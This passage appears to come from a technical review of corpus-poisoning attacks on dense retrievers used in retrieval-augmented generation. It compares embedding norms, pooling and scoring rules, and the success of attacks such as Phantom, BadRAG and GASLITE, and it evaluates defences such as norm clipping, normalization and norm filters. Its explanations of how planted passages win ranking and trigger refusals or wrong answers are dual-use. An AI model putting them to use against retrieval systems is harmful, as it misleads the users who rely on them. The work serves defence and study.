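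Layer normalization shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of 768 such entries add up to 768, so the vector's norm is √768, or about 27.7, for any text. The model then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry, which lets the norm vary somewhat and gives each model its own typical norm. ANCE's scores in the single-query tests range only from 698 to 719, which fits this well, since two vectors of norm √768 have a dot product of at most 768.

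Models in the BERT family, including Contriever and mMPNet, apply layer normalization to every token's vector at the end of each layer. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) shows that embedding models combine tokens through weighted averages, and an average has a small norm when its vectors point in different directions. With CLS pooling, the final layer normalization comes after the last of these averages and restores the norm, whereas mean pooling averages the vectors after that normalization, so nothing restores the norm.

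The average of two token vectors of norm 10 also has norm 10 if they point the same way. Its norm falls to 7.1 if they are 90 degrees apart and to 1.7 if they are 160 degrees apart.

There is a limit to how much an attacker can gain by aligning token vectors, though. For token vectors x₁ to xₙ with average μ,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + S$$

where S is the average squared distance of the token vectors from μ. Perfect alignment reduces S to zero. If the token vectors keep their norms, that multiplies the norm of the average by

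$$\sqrt{1 + S/\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

A fivefold increase would require S in ordinary text to be about 24 times the squared norm of the average, which means ordinary token vectors would have to cancel each other almost completely.

Aligning token vectors may not account for the whole increase in norm. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) uses the ratio of token spread to the squared norm of the average to measure how concentrated a text's token vectors are. Its results suggest that parts of the Transformer pull a text's token vectors together and that fine-tuning concentrates them further. The more concentrated they are in ordinary text, the less an attacker can gain by aligning them. These measurements are of ordinary text and may not apply to Contriever. If they do, some of the increase must come from longer token vectors, which the learned scaling after layer normalization permits.

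None of the attack papers tests the pooling explanation. Dragon+'s small increase would fit if it also uses a single token's vector, but Li and colleagues do not describe its pooling. The evidence for mean pooling is limited because the only two dot-product retrievers with mean pooling in Ben-Tov and Sharif's set are versions of Contriever, and something else about Contriever could be responsible. For instance, Feng and Watanabe attribute the correlation between norm and relevance on Contriever to its contrastive pretraining, so an attack that imitates relevance might also raise the norm.

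Someone could test this by training the same base model twice with the dot product, changing only the pooling, and attacking both versions. Measuring the individual token vectors of ordinary and optimized passages on Contriever would take less compute and would show whether optimization aligns the vectors or lengthens them.

### Passages that copy the query or read fluently

All of the norms above belong to passages that contain optimized gibberish. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states the usual premise of norm-based detection more broadly, that poisoned texts are likely to have abnormally large norms because attackers want high similarity to the target queries. This premise is reasonable for gradient-based attacks on Contriever, but there is less reason to expect a large norm from a passage that copies the query, since copying already brings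 the embedding's direction closer to the query's.

Ben-Tov and Sharif give no norms for these passages, and the available scores can be explained without raised norms. On Contriever-MS, passages with a copied query scored 1.62 on average, less than the 1.97 of the genuine passage about Hopalong Cassidy's horse. These scores come from different sets of queries and do not rule out a moderate increase in norm.

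*Prevented is Not Protected* offers indirect evidence that poisoning can work without a norm advantage. To account for differences in text length, it repeats its tests on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA with the same 512-token limit for all passages, once with the dot product and once with normalized embeddings. Both times, five planted passages still led the system to the attacker's chosen answer at a high rate, and large norms cannot explain the result with normalized embeddings.

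Nobody has reported embedding norms for fluent passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif produced more natural text by penalizing strings to which a language model assigns low probability, but they tested these variants on E5, which scores by cosine similarity, so raising the norm would not have improved the attack's score. A fluency requirement leaves the attacker fewer tokens to choose from at each position. This might keep the norm down on a retriever like Contriever, but nobody has yet reported whether a readable passage can reach a norm near 8.5 there.

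## Comparing retrievers and swapping the scoring rule

To test whether the dot product makes a retriever easier to poison, researchers can attack many retrievers and compare those that use the dot product with those that use cosine similarity. They can also keep one retriever and change only the formula that ranks its passages.

### One scoring rule, very different success rates

Zhong and colleagues attacked five single-vector retrievers that all use the dot product. When they planted 50 passages in the Natural Questions corpus, at least one reached the top 20 for 99.4% of test queries on Contriever but only 18.8% on DPR-nq. Li and colleagues reran the same code, with five random seeds for attacks of one or ten passages and a single run for 50. Each cell below gives the original success rate, then the rerun's.

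| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.6% / 7.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |

All five retrievers use the same scoring rule, so the rule alone cannot explain these differences. It may still matter indirectly, because an attacker can exploit the dot product's sensitivity to norm only by finding text with a large norm, and that seems much easier on Contriever.

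Planting more passages narrows the gap. When Zhong and colleagues planted 500, less than 0.02% of the corpus, their attack reached at least 50% of queries on all five retrievers. They also tried two systems that don't compare single vectors. ColBERT represents each text by many vectors, and 50 planted passages reached the top 20 for 11.5% of queries, or 20.1% when the passages had 250 tokens instead of 50. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, never returned a planted passage.

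### The disagreement over Contriever-MS

The rerun matches the original closely on Contriever and ANCE. On Contriever-MS, a single passage reached 48.4% of queries in the rerun and 0.5% in the original. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original and asked about it, but had received no reply.

A single typo wouldn't explain the difference between the papers, because the original figures for Contriever-MS are lower in all six settings that both report, three on Natural Questions and three on MS MARCO. Zhong and colleagues also give the same 80.9% for 50 passages in a separate test of text length. Random variation is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the five reruns with one passage had a standard deviation of only 1.3 percentage points. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or the code, but that is a guess.

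The higher figures look more reliable because Li and colleagues' own faster version of the attack gave 44.6%, 82.5% and 95.4% for one, ten and 50 passages, close to their results with the original code. The average for one passage is less certain, since the faster version's results varied widely between seeds.

Li and colleagues' MS MARCO figures need more caution because they probably come from only 43 test queries. The paper lists 6,980 for that dataset, but its five single-run results with the original code (97.7%, 95.3%, 4.7%, 25.6% and 11.6%) all correspond to whole numbers of queries out of 43. If so, a single query moves a result by 2.3 points. Some of the MS MARCO figures in the original paper, such as 0.1% for DPR-nq, cannot come from 43 queries, so the two papers may not have used the same test set.

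### What training changes

Contriever-MS has the same architecture, pooling and scoring rule as Contriever, but had further training on labelled MS MARCO data. In the reruns, this training cut the success rate of a single passage from 80.1% to 48.4% on Natural Questions and from 62.3% to 9.8% on MS MARCO. It made much less difference against 50 passages, which still reached over 95% of queries on both datasets.

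The larger drop on MS MARCO fits Ben-Tov and Sharif's suggestion that retrievers are easier to attack on queries unlike those they trained on. Contriever never trained on MS MARCO. In their tests on that dataset, it was the only retriever for which pasting sample queries into a passage worked as an attack on a whole concept. Such a passage needs no optimization, so at least part of Contriever's weakness does not come from attackers searching for large norms.

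The two DPR models also share an architecture and a scoring rule but differ in training data. With 50 passages on Natural Questions, the success rate was 18.8% for DPR-nq and 28.3% for DPR-mul in the original experiment, and 7.0% and 24.4% in the rerun. Training data can therefore change a retriever's vulnerability severalfold even when the scoring rule stays the same, so it is hard to attribute a difference between two unrelated models to their scoring rules.

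### Cosine and dot-product retrievers under the same attack

Five of the nine retrievers Ben-Tov and Sharif tested use cosine similarity, and four use the dot product. GASLITE optimized new passages for each model under that model's own scoring rule, which makes the comparison fairer to the attacker than reusing passages written for another rule.

In the concept attacks, one planted passage reached the top 10 for 100% of held-out queries on Contriever. With ten passages, the success rate averaged over eight concepts exceeded 50% on six of the nine retrievers. Only four of the nine use the dot product, so at least two of those six must use cosine similarity. When the passages only had to reach the top 100, ten of them were enough for the attack to succeed for nearly all queries on all nine retrievers.

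Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product models are more vulnerable, which they describe as a correlation. It is weak evidence for a general rule. If the scoring rule made no difference and the labels were assigned at random, the two Contriever models, assuming they are the most vulnerable of the nine, would both be in the dot-product group one time in six. The evidence is weaker still because Contriever-MS is a further-trained version of Contriever, so the two are not independent examples.

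Vulnerability also varies within the cosine group. E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, and Ben-Tov and Sharif link this to E5's embeddings being concentrated in fewer directions. Differences between models could also reflect how well the optimizer works on each, but this seems to be a minor factor in the concept attacks, because GASLITE achieved most of the success of their simulated centroid attack on every retriever.

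The optimizer matters more when the attack is weaker. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used Zhong and colleagues' method on single known queries, it reached the top 10 for every query on three of the cosine retrievers but for only 49% of queries on Contriever. From that test alone, one might have concluded that Contriever was unusually robust.

### Retrievers built on large language models

Newer retrievers often use a large language model in place of a smaller encoder such as BERT. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports that these models resist white-box corpus poisoning better than the older encoders do.

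This comparison doesn't isolate the scoring rule either. The paper's general description allows relevance to be either cosine similarity or the dot product, and each model keeps the pooling method its developers chose. The language models also differ from the older encoders in size and training, and in most of them each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The paper describes attention direction as a plausible but unconfirmed contributor to robustness. Converting models to attend in both directions made no consistent difference. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be more robust.

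Ben-Tov and Sharif's results with GASLITE are less reassuring. On concept queries, the smallest Qwen3 embedding model (0.6 billion parameters) was about as vulnerable as the average of their nine main retrievers. Stella, a 1.5-billion-parameter retriever also built on a language model, was slightly more robust, but they suspect that GASLITE would do better against it if they tuned the attack for larger models. Language-model retrievers may therefore appear robust partly because of the choice of attack.

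### Swapping the rule on one retriever

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* removes most of these confounds by testing 13 attacks on Contriever under both scoring rules, with the same corpus and language model (GPT-4o-mini). The system retrieves five passages per question, and each type of attack has 100 target questions.

The largest changes are in two attacks, BadRAG and Phantom. Both are designed to make the system refuse any question that contains a chosen trigger, such as a company's name. The benchmark measures their success by the share of questions that the system answers with "I don't know", rather than by the retrieval-based success rate used so far. It measures retrieval separately with an F1 score, which combines the share of the top five passages that the attacker planted with the share of planted passages that reached the top five. An F1 of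 1 means the planted passages filled the top five, and 0 means none appeared there.

| Attack | Dataset | Refusals, cosine | Refusals, dot product | F1, cosine | F1, dot product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAG | Natural Questions | 35% | 81% | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| BadRAG | HotpotQA | 30% | 77% | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| BadRAG | MS MARCO | 6% | 72% | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Phantom | Natural Questions | 0% | 97% | 0.00 | 0.95 |
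| Phantom | HotpotQA | 0% | 97% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Phantom | MS MARCO | 0% | 97% | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The F1 scores matter because refusals can have other causes. Against ANCE under cosine similarity, the same two attacks placed no passages in the top five, yet the system still refused 35% of questions. On Contriever, refusals and retrieval of planted passages rise together, so the swap has a real effect there.

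The success rates of the other 11 attacks changed by at most nine percentage points on Natural Questions, and two of them fell slightly under the dot product. Small changes mean little here, because the benchmark reports both 51% and 55% for Su and colleagues' attack under cosine similarity in what appears to be the same setting.

The type of target probably explains much of this contrast. Ten of the 11 attacks target one known question at a time, and most of them copy the question into the passage, so its embedding already points in roughly the right direction. BadRAG and Phantom have to match many different questions that share only a trigger. As the geometry suggests, a large norm helps most when no single direction is close to all the queries. The eleventh attack, AgentPoison, also uses a trigger and succeeds 99% of the time under both rules. But its attacker also optimizes the trigger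 and puts it in the planted passage, so the passage and the queries share text.

### Why Phantom may fail completely under cosine

Phantom's objective offers a more specific explanation. It rewards a passage for scoring higher on questions with the trigger than on questions without it, so that the passage stays hidden from other users. Let u be the embedding of a question with the trigger and v the embedding of the same question without it, both with norm 1, and let c be the cosine between them. If the attacker maximizes the difference between the two scores,

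$$p \cdot u - p \cdot v = p \cdot (u - v)$$

then the best direction for the passage is that of u − v. Its cosine with u is

$$\frac{(u - v)\cdot u}{\lVert u - v \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - c}{2}}$$

Adding a word or two to a question probably doesn't move its embedding far. If c is 0.9, the ideal passage has a cosine of only about 0.22 with the questions it targets. Under cosine similarity, it would rank below any legitimate passage with a cosine above 0.22. Under the dot product, it could still outrank a legitimate passage with a cosine of 0.8 if its norm were at least 3.6 times as large.

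This would account for Phantom's jump from 0% to 97%. BadRAG also compares questions with and without the trigger, but it uses a different formula and did not fail completely under cosine similarity. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, but measuring the norms and cosines of the planted passages would.

If the explanation is right, the attacker couldn't fix Phantom by rerunning the same optimization with cosine similarity, because u − v would still be the best direction. The attacker would have to put more weight on similarity to questions that contain the trigger and accept that the passage would sometimes appear for other questions.

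### Whether the attacks were optimized for cosine

If the experimenters optimized the passages for the dot product and then ranked them by cosine similarity, the swap measures only how well those passages transfer to a different rule. An attacker who knows that the system uses cosine similarity would optimize for it from the start.

The benchmark probably reused the passages. The benchmark paper describes the test as a switch of similarity measure and attributes the poor results to the two attacks' "limited robustness under cosine similarity". Its discussions of the swap and the two attacks don't mention optimizing new passages for cosine. The paper also says the original attacks were reproduced faithfully, and Ben-Tov and Sharif list Phantom among the earlier work that focuses on dot-product models. This evidence isn't conclusive, but the cosine figures are best read as a minimum for what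 an attacker could achieve.

Seven of the 13 attacks don't use the retriever's weights, so their passages don't depend on the scoring rule, and any systematic difference comes from how the retriever ranks them. These attacks barely differ on the original Natural Questions corpus, where few legitimate passages compete with them. The benchmark also has an expanded version, for which GPT-4o-mini wrote five more correct passages per question, each beginning with the question itself.

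On the expanded corpus, the seven attacks succeed for 14% of questions on average under cosine similarity and 28% under the dot product. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AS, which combines the copied question with a template that presents the correct answer as outdated or wrong, rises from 13% to 46%.

The dot product therefore helped even attackers who never tried to raise a norm. Perhaps their passages have larger norms than the correct passages that GPT-4o-mini wrote, but confirming this would require measuring both.

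These results also complicate the benchmark's conclusion that the dot product is riskier particularly when the attacker has the retriever's weights. On the original corpus, that conclusion depends on BadRAG and Phantom. Without them, the dot product adds about one percentage point on average for the four remaining attacks that use the weights and about three for the seven that don't. On the expanded corpus, the dot product raises the six attacks that use the weights from 7% to 14%, a smaller gain in percentage points than for the other seven.

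BadRAG and Phantom reach at most 1% on the expanded corpus under either scoring rule. Five benign passages that repeat the question are enough to push the attacks' passages out of the top five, even with the dot product. Any norm advantage the two attacks had on Contriever was too small to lift their passages above close matches.

### What the two kinds of comparison support

Swapping the scoring rule gives better evidence that the rule matters than comparing retrievers does, because training, pooling and the embeddings stay the same. On Contriever, some attacks on broad sets of questions succeed with the dot product, but the same passages would probably fail with cosine similarity. The effect is likely to be unusually large there, because Contriever has the largest measured norms for optimized passages. On a model like ANCE, whose norms barely vary, the two rules should rank passages almost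 identically.

Comparing retrievers covers more models than swapping the scoring rule does, and it lets the attacker optimize for the rule each model actually uses. It shows that cosine retrievers can also be highly vulnerable, at least to attacks on a single concept. It doesn't establish that dot-product retrievers are more vulnerable as a class. Its clearest examples are two versions of Contriever, and DPR-nq resisted Zhong and colleagues' attack fairly well despite using the dot product.

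The most useful missing experiment would be to optimize one set of passages for the dot product and another for cosine similarity, then rank both sets under both rules. Running it on Contriever, ANCE and a few other models would show how much cosine similarity protects against an attacker who knows the scoring rule, and how much passages fail because they were optimized for a different rule.

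## Trials of norm clipping, normalization and norm filters

An operator with a dot-product retriever can remove an attacker's norm advantage by shortening the longest passage embeddings (clipping), giving every embedding the same length (normalization), or deleting passages whose embeddings are too long (norm filtering). On Contriever models, each method has stopped nearly all passages that attackers optimized without considering a norm limit. But all three also affect honest passages, and on some retrievers the honest passages with long embeddings are often the ones users need.

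### Clipping on Contriever

Zhong and colleagues tested clipping on Contriever, using the Natural Questions corpus. They tried four values of the limit α, as well as no clipping and a limit close to zero, which amounts to cosine similarity. Accuracy is the share of queries for which the retriever finds a correct passage in the top 20 when the corpus contains no planted passages. Attack success is also measured on the top 20.

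| Limit α | Attack success rate | Retrieval accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clipping | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Close to 0 (cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Even the loosest limit, an α of 2.25, blocks most of the attack. Li and colleagues measured an average norm of about 8.5 for optimized passages on Contriever, and a passage with that norm keeps only 26% of its score under this limit. An unpoisoned passage with the average norm they measured, 1.69, keeps its full score.

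The limit of 1.75 gives the best balance. It does better than 2.25 and 2.00 in both columns, and tightening it to 1.50 lowers accuracy by 1.2 points while protecting another 0.4% of queries. Zhong and colleagues report that the 1.75 limit reduces attack success by 99.4% and retrieval performance by 6%. Both are relative changes, from 99.4% to 0.6% and from 56.7% to 53.4%. They seem to have picked this limit after seeing all the results, so an operator who fixes a limit in advance should expect slightly worse results.

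However, the table probably overstates how much clipping reduces accuracy during an attack. Planted passages take up places in the top 20, so accuracy without clipping is likely to be below 56.7% on a poisoned corpus.

### Why accuracy does not fall steadily

Accuracy drops by 4.3 points at the loosest limit, recovers by a point as the limit tightens, and then falls again.

The first drop means that for at least 4.3% of the queries, or about 148 of 3,452, the correct passage had an embedding norm above the limit of 2.25. Clipping can push a correct passage out of the top 20 only by shortening its embedding. If the embedding is already within the limit, the passage keeps its score while the scores of passages over the limit fall, so its rank cannot get worse. This assumes that its score is positive, as nearly all scores near the top are. Norms above 2.25 are at least a third larger than the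 average passage norm that Li and colleagues measured, although they used a different corpus.

Some legitimate passages rightly rank high on Contriever partly because their embeddings have large norms. The main drawback of every defense in this section is that it can lower the rank of these passages or remove them.

The recovery between 2.25 and 1.75 could be real or due to chance. A tighter limit hurts correct passages with long embeddings and helps those with short ones, because their longer competitors lose more of their scores. Either effect can be larger at a given limit. But the recovery is only about 35 queries, and the published table doesn't show how many queries changed in each direction.

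These figures are all for Contriever, where norms have an unusually large effect on the ranking. On a retriever like ANCE, clipping would hardly change the ranking at any limit.

### What the success rates measure

The success rates in the table probably describe an attacker who doesn't know about the clipping. Zhong and colleagues don't mention optimizing new passages for each limit, and the 99.4% without clipping is the same figure as in their main experiment with 50 passages, so they most likely scored those 50 passages again.

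The passages were optimized for the dot product, which rewards the length of an embedding as well as its direction. When one replacement token improved the direction and another increased the length, the optimizer chose whichever raised the dot product more. The resulting directions were poor. Under cosine similarity, which ignores length, the 50 passages together reached the top 20 for at most one or two of the 3,452 queries.

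If the attacker optimized against the clipped score, increasing an embedding's length beyond α would not raise its score, so the search would concentrate on direction. This would probably recover some of the attack's success. Even under cosine similarity, GASLITE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif optimize for each retriever's own similarity function, had some success against varied queries and much more against single concepts.

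Zhong and colleagues expected some attacks to escape norm-based defenses, including attacks on a narrower set of queries, where an embedding's direction alone can achieve more, and attacks on multi-vector retrievers such as ColBERT.

### Filtering out long embeddings

A norm filter checks embedding norms against a limit, as clipping does, but deletes a passage that exceeds it instead of shortening the embedding. If an honest passage has norm 2 and the limit is 1.75, clipping lowers its score by an eighth, so it may still rank first for a query that it matches well, whereas a filter with the same limit removes it for every query.

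Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a norm filter on Contriever-MS against their concept attacks, with ten planted passages per concept. They set the threshold at the largest norm of any unpoisoned passage. The filter caught the ordinary GASLITE passages. This fits the earlier estimate that one such passage had a norm of at least 2.79, on a model where 2 is already high. A version of the attack that penalizes large embedding norms sometimes got past the filter.

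A filter can work this well only if optimized passages have larger norms than every honest passage. On Dragon+, Li and colleagues found that the average norm of optimized passages was only 8% larger than that of honest ones. Many optimized passages probably fall below the largest honest norm, so a filter with its threshold there would miss them.

### A benchmark in which the filter caught nothing

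*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests a norm filter against 13 attacks and finds it almost useless. The filter computes each passage's norm with the retriever's embedding model and flags passages whose norm is above a threshold. The retriever is Contriever, but it ranks by cosine similarity and returns five passages per question. Detection accuracy is the share of retrieved passages the filter classifies correctly, and the miss rate is the share of planted passages it fails to flag.

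On Natural Questions, the results by type of attack are as follows:

| Type of attack | Planted share of results | Detection accuracy | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer to a known question (7 attacks) | 78–96% | 4–22% | 90–100% | 0% |
| Refusal to answer a known question (3 attacks) | 75–83% | 17–25% | 81–95% | 0% |
| Refusal on a trigger: AgentPoison | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
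| Refusal on a trigger: BadRAG | 37% | 63% | 51% | 0% |
| Refusal on a trigger: Phantom | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first column reports the benchmark's F1 score as the planted share. The two are equal if the attacker plants five passages per question, which is the only number that allows an F1 of 1 with five results.

For each of the 13 attacks, the planted share and the detection accuracy add up to exactly 100%, and the same is true on HotpotQA. A filter that never flagged anything would give this result, because its accuracy would equal the share of passages that were not planted. The false-positive rate of zero is also consistent with such a filter.

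A filter that flags nothing should miss 100% of planted passages, so the miss rates need another explanation. The benchmark probably averages over questions and counts a miss rate of zero for any question where no planted passage was retrieved. If so, the 51% for BadRAG means that its passages reached the top five for about half of the questions, and Phantom's perfect result means that its passages never did.

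The filter also had a negligible effect on the system's answers. With it on, each attack's success rate on Natural Questions stayed within four percentage points of its rate with no defense.

The benchmark attributes this result to the variety of texts in the corpus, which makes it hard to find a threshold that separates planted passages from legitimate ones. That difficulty could well lead someone to set the threshold too high. But a threshold that is hard to set would normally produce a mixture of hits, misses and false alarms, and here the filter seems to have flagged nothing.

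Another possible cause is that the filter ran after the embeddings were normalized. Systems that rank by cosine similarity often normalize embeddings before storing them. If the filter measured the stored vectors, every norm would be 1 and no threshold above 1 could flag anything. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a study of how researchers evaluate defenses for RAG, note that a norm test does nothing on unit-length vectors. The benchmark describes its threshold only as appropriate, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

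BadRAG's results on HotpotQA make it less likely that the planted passages had ordinary norms. BadRAG's share of the results rose from 40% to 87% when the dot product replaced cosine similarity. If the passages were the same in both runs, they must have had larger norms than the legitimate passages they displaced. Yet the attack's success rate was still about 30% with the norm filter.

A filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text, reduced it to 1%, so at least the text was easy to recognize as abnormal. (Some of the benchmark's perplexity figures for other attacks contradict one another, but here the detection rates and the drop in refusals agree.)

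The larger problem with this test is that it runs the filter under cosine similarity, where the filter has little to remove. Passages that rely on a large norm, like Phantom's, never reach the results, and most of the other attacks copy a known question, which doesn't require a large norm. A trial under the dot product would be more useful, because Phantom's passages fill nearly all of the top five results there and the filter would probably do much better.

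The benchmark is still good evidence for the narrower point that many poisoning attacks don't depend on norms and that a norm filter can't be expected to stop them.

### Choosing a threshold

A filter that rejects passages with norms above the largest honest norm rarely rejects honest passages. Suppose the operator computes the maximum over n honest passages and later adds another from the same kind of source. The chance that the new passage has the largest norm of all n + 1 is 1/(n + 1). With 8.8 million passages, as in MS MARCO, the filter would wrongly reject about one new honest passage in 8.8 million.

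This rule is vulnerable because a single passage sets the threshold. If a planted passage has the largest norm in the corpus when the operator computes the maximum, its norm becomes the threshold, and the filter will let through any passage with a smaller norm. A legitimate passage with an unusually large norm could have the same effect. The operator needs a corpus that is known to be clean, which is hard to get when the text comes from public websites.

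A percentile threshold is more stable, because a few extreme passages barely move it. But it guarantees false positives. At the 99th percentile, the filter would delete about 88,000 of MS MARCO's passages, too many to review by hand. If an attacker had planted ten, the filter would delete about 8,800 legitimate passages for each planted one.

The harm to users is likely to be greater than 1%, because dot-product search favours long embeddings. In Liu and colleagues' collections, the longest 5% of items filled most of the top-10 places. If text embeddings were similarly skewed, a filter at the 95th percentile would delete most of the results users currently see. The clipping results suggest a milder effect on Contriever, where a filter at 2.25 would delete the correct passage for at least 4.3% of the queries.

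An operator could instead set the percentile on passages that the system actually retrieves for ordinary queries. This ties the false-positive rate to what users see, at least on the queries used for the calculation. It can still drift. Kumar and Sahaym applied several published detectors to four corpora and compared the intended false-positive rates with the actual ones:

- A perplexity filter aimed at 1% and wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest passages.
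- DRS, which looks for embeddings that deviate in directions where honest embeddings hardly vary, also aimed at 1% but wrongly flagged 10.3%.

Neither detector measures norms, but a norm threshold set at a percentile would rely on the same assumption that future benign passages will resemble those used for calibration.

This assumption could fail for short texts, whose embeddings may have larger norms when a retriever averages its token vectors. A threshold calculated from full paragraphs could then remove headings, captions or one-line answers. Separate thresholds for different text lengths would be a simple remedy, but attackers could then choose the length that suits them best.

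Of 21 published evaluations of RAG defenses that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Some evaluations report only how well a detector ranks passages, for instance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a planted passage higher than a genuine one. This can hide a failure at the threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical texts with shuffled words to match the length of genuine ones, their own detector still had an AUROC of 0.953, but the share of planted texts it missed at its fixed threshold rose from zero to 98.6%.

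The same caution applies to plots in which optimized passages have clearly larger norms than ordinary ones. They show that a good threshold exists for those passages, but an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the attack.

The benchmark's results for a different defense, TrustRAG, suggest how much false positives can reduce accuracy. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages into clusters, discards clusters that look suspicious, and has the language model answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. On the expanded Natural Questions corpus, which contains extra correct passages, it discarded every legitimate passage in the tests with BadRAG and Phantom. Correct answers fell from 99% to 75% with BadRAG and from 100% to 72% with Phantom. Almost no planted passages had reached the top five in these tests, so nearly all of the loss came from false positives.

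### Norm as a sign of relevance

The clipping results suggest that embeddings with large norms help Contriever find correct passages. Feng and Watanabe tested this directly by training retrievers under different scoring rules and measuring how well they ranked unpoisoned text.

One of their tests changes the similarity function after training. They trained Contriever with normalized queries and unnormalized passages, so that it could use passage norms, and then ranked passages with and without those norms, using the same embeddings. The retriever scored 33.4 on NDCG@10 with passage norms and 27.3 without them. NDCG@10 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results. The embeddings' directions were identical in both cases, so the 6.1-point difference comes from the norms.

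They also compared the norms of relevant and irrelevant passages on each dataset, using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread. A scoring rule that keeps passage norms tended to help more on datasets where this difference was larger. The correlation was 0.57 for Contriever and 0.68 for RetroMAE, another retriever built on BERT, which leaves more than half of the variation between datasets unexplained.

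Still, an operator with some labelled queries could quickly compute Cohen's d before deciding whether to normalize. A value near zero would suggest that discarding norms will do little harm to retrieval.

The meaning of the norm is less clear. Feng and Watanabe suggest that it may reflect how specific or informative a passage is, because norms help most on datasets unlike the training data. On queries similar to those in training, keeping passage norms improved Contriever's score by 1% to 2% over cosine similarity. On BRIGHT, where matching a query with the right passage takes some reasoning, the score rose by 72%, from 7.4 to 12.7. That percentage is high in large part because the starting score was low.

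Norms do not carry this information in every model. Feng and Watanabe trained a retriever from Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose language model, and found that using passage norms made its rankings worse, even with 503,000 training examples. They think such a model has to learn the connection between norm and relevance from scratch, whereas Contriever had already learned it in earlier training on pairs of related texts.

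### Normalizing after training or from the start

Normalizing the embeddings of a trained dot-product model discards information that the model learned to store in the norm. A model trained with normalized passages can't use the norm this way, so it has to encode everything relevant in the direction. Ignoring norms should therefore reduce retrieval quality less if the model was trained with normalization.

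Feng and Watanabe's main experiment supports this. They trained each model under four rules: normalizing both queries and passages (cosine similarity), only the passages, neither (the dot product), and only the queries. Passage norms can affect the ranking only under the last two rules.

The table gives NDCG@10 on BEIR (search tasks from many fields), BRIGHT, and questions that require several passages to answer. For these results, Contriever and RetroMAE were trained on 82,000 examples and Qwen3 on 503,000.

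| Model and test | Both normalized | Passages only | Neither | Queries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever, BEIR | 41.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| Contriever, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 9.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Contriever, multi-passage questions | 51.4 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| RetroMAE, BEIR | 38.3 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 41.1 |
| RetroMAE, BRIGHT | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| RetroMAE, multi-passage questions | 50.7 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 54.8 |
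| Qwen3, BEIR | 44.8 | 45.3 | 13.4 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3, BRIGHT | 11.1 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3, multi-passage questions | 54.6 | 57.6 | 16.8 | 47.2 |

Normalizing only the passages is the most interesting option for security because it resists large norms exactly as well as cosine similarity does and scored higher in every row. On RetroMAE and Qwen3, it also scored at least as well as both rules that use passage norms. On Contriever, it trailed the better of those two rules by 1.5 points on BEIR, 2.9 on BRIGHT and 0.7 on the multi-passage questions.

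It may seem odd that normalizing only the passages can beat cosine similarity when the two rules rank any fixed set of embeddings identically. The difference arises in training. The models learn by assigning probabilities to a relevant passage and several irrelevant ones, based on

$$\exp\left(20\,\lVert q\rVert\cos\theta\right)$$

where 20 is a fixed scale and, under cosine similarity, the query norm is 1. If the query norm can vary, the model can make the probabilities sharper for some queries than for others, and queries with long embeddings have more influence on what it learns. At search time the query norm cancels out, but the improved directions remain. When Feng and Watanabe ranked by cosine similarity, models trained with only the passages normalized beat those trained with cosine similarity by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

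When Zhong and colleagues switched an already trained Contriever to cosine similarity, its accuracy fell by 6.9 points, or 12% of the original figure. In Feng and Watanabe's BEIR results, Contriever scored 6% lower when trained with cosine similarity than when trained with the dot product, and 2% lower with only the passages normalized. The two papers use different tests and measures, so the comparison is rough, but much of the loss in the clipping table probably comes from changing the similarity function after training.

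Normalizing only the passages does not always beat cosine similarity. With only 82,000 training examples, Qwen3 did about equally well on BEIR with either method, but on the multi-passage questions it scored 44.1 with only the passages normalized and 49.2 with cosine similarity. Qwen3 did very badly with the dot product, whichever amount of training data was used. Someone building a retriever from a general-purpose language model therefore has good reason to normalize passages even if attacks are not a concern.

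Feng and Watanabe also propose a way to predict, before training, whether to normalize queries or passages. It uses a property of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the embeddings. The prediction was right for all three models, but the values for the two options were very close each time (3.83 and 3.84 on a logarithmic scale for Contriever). Three correct predictions by such small margins are weak evidence for the method. An operator worried about poisoning would also have a separate reason to normalize the passages.

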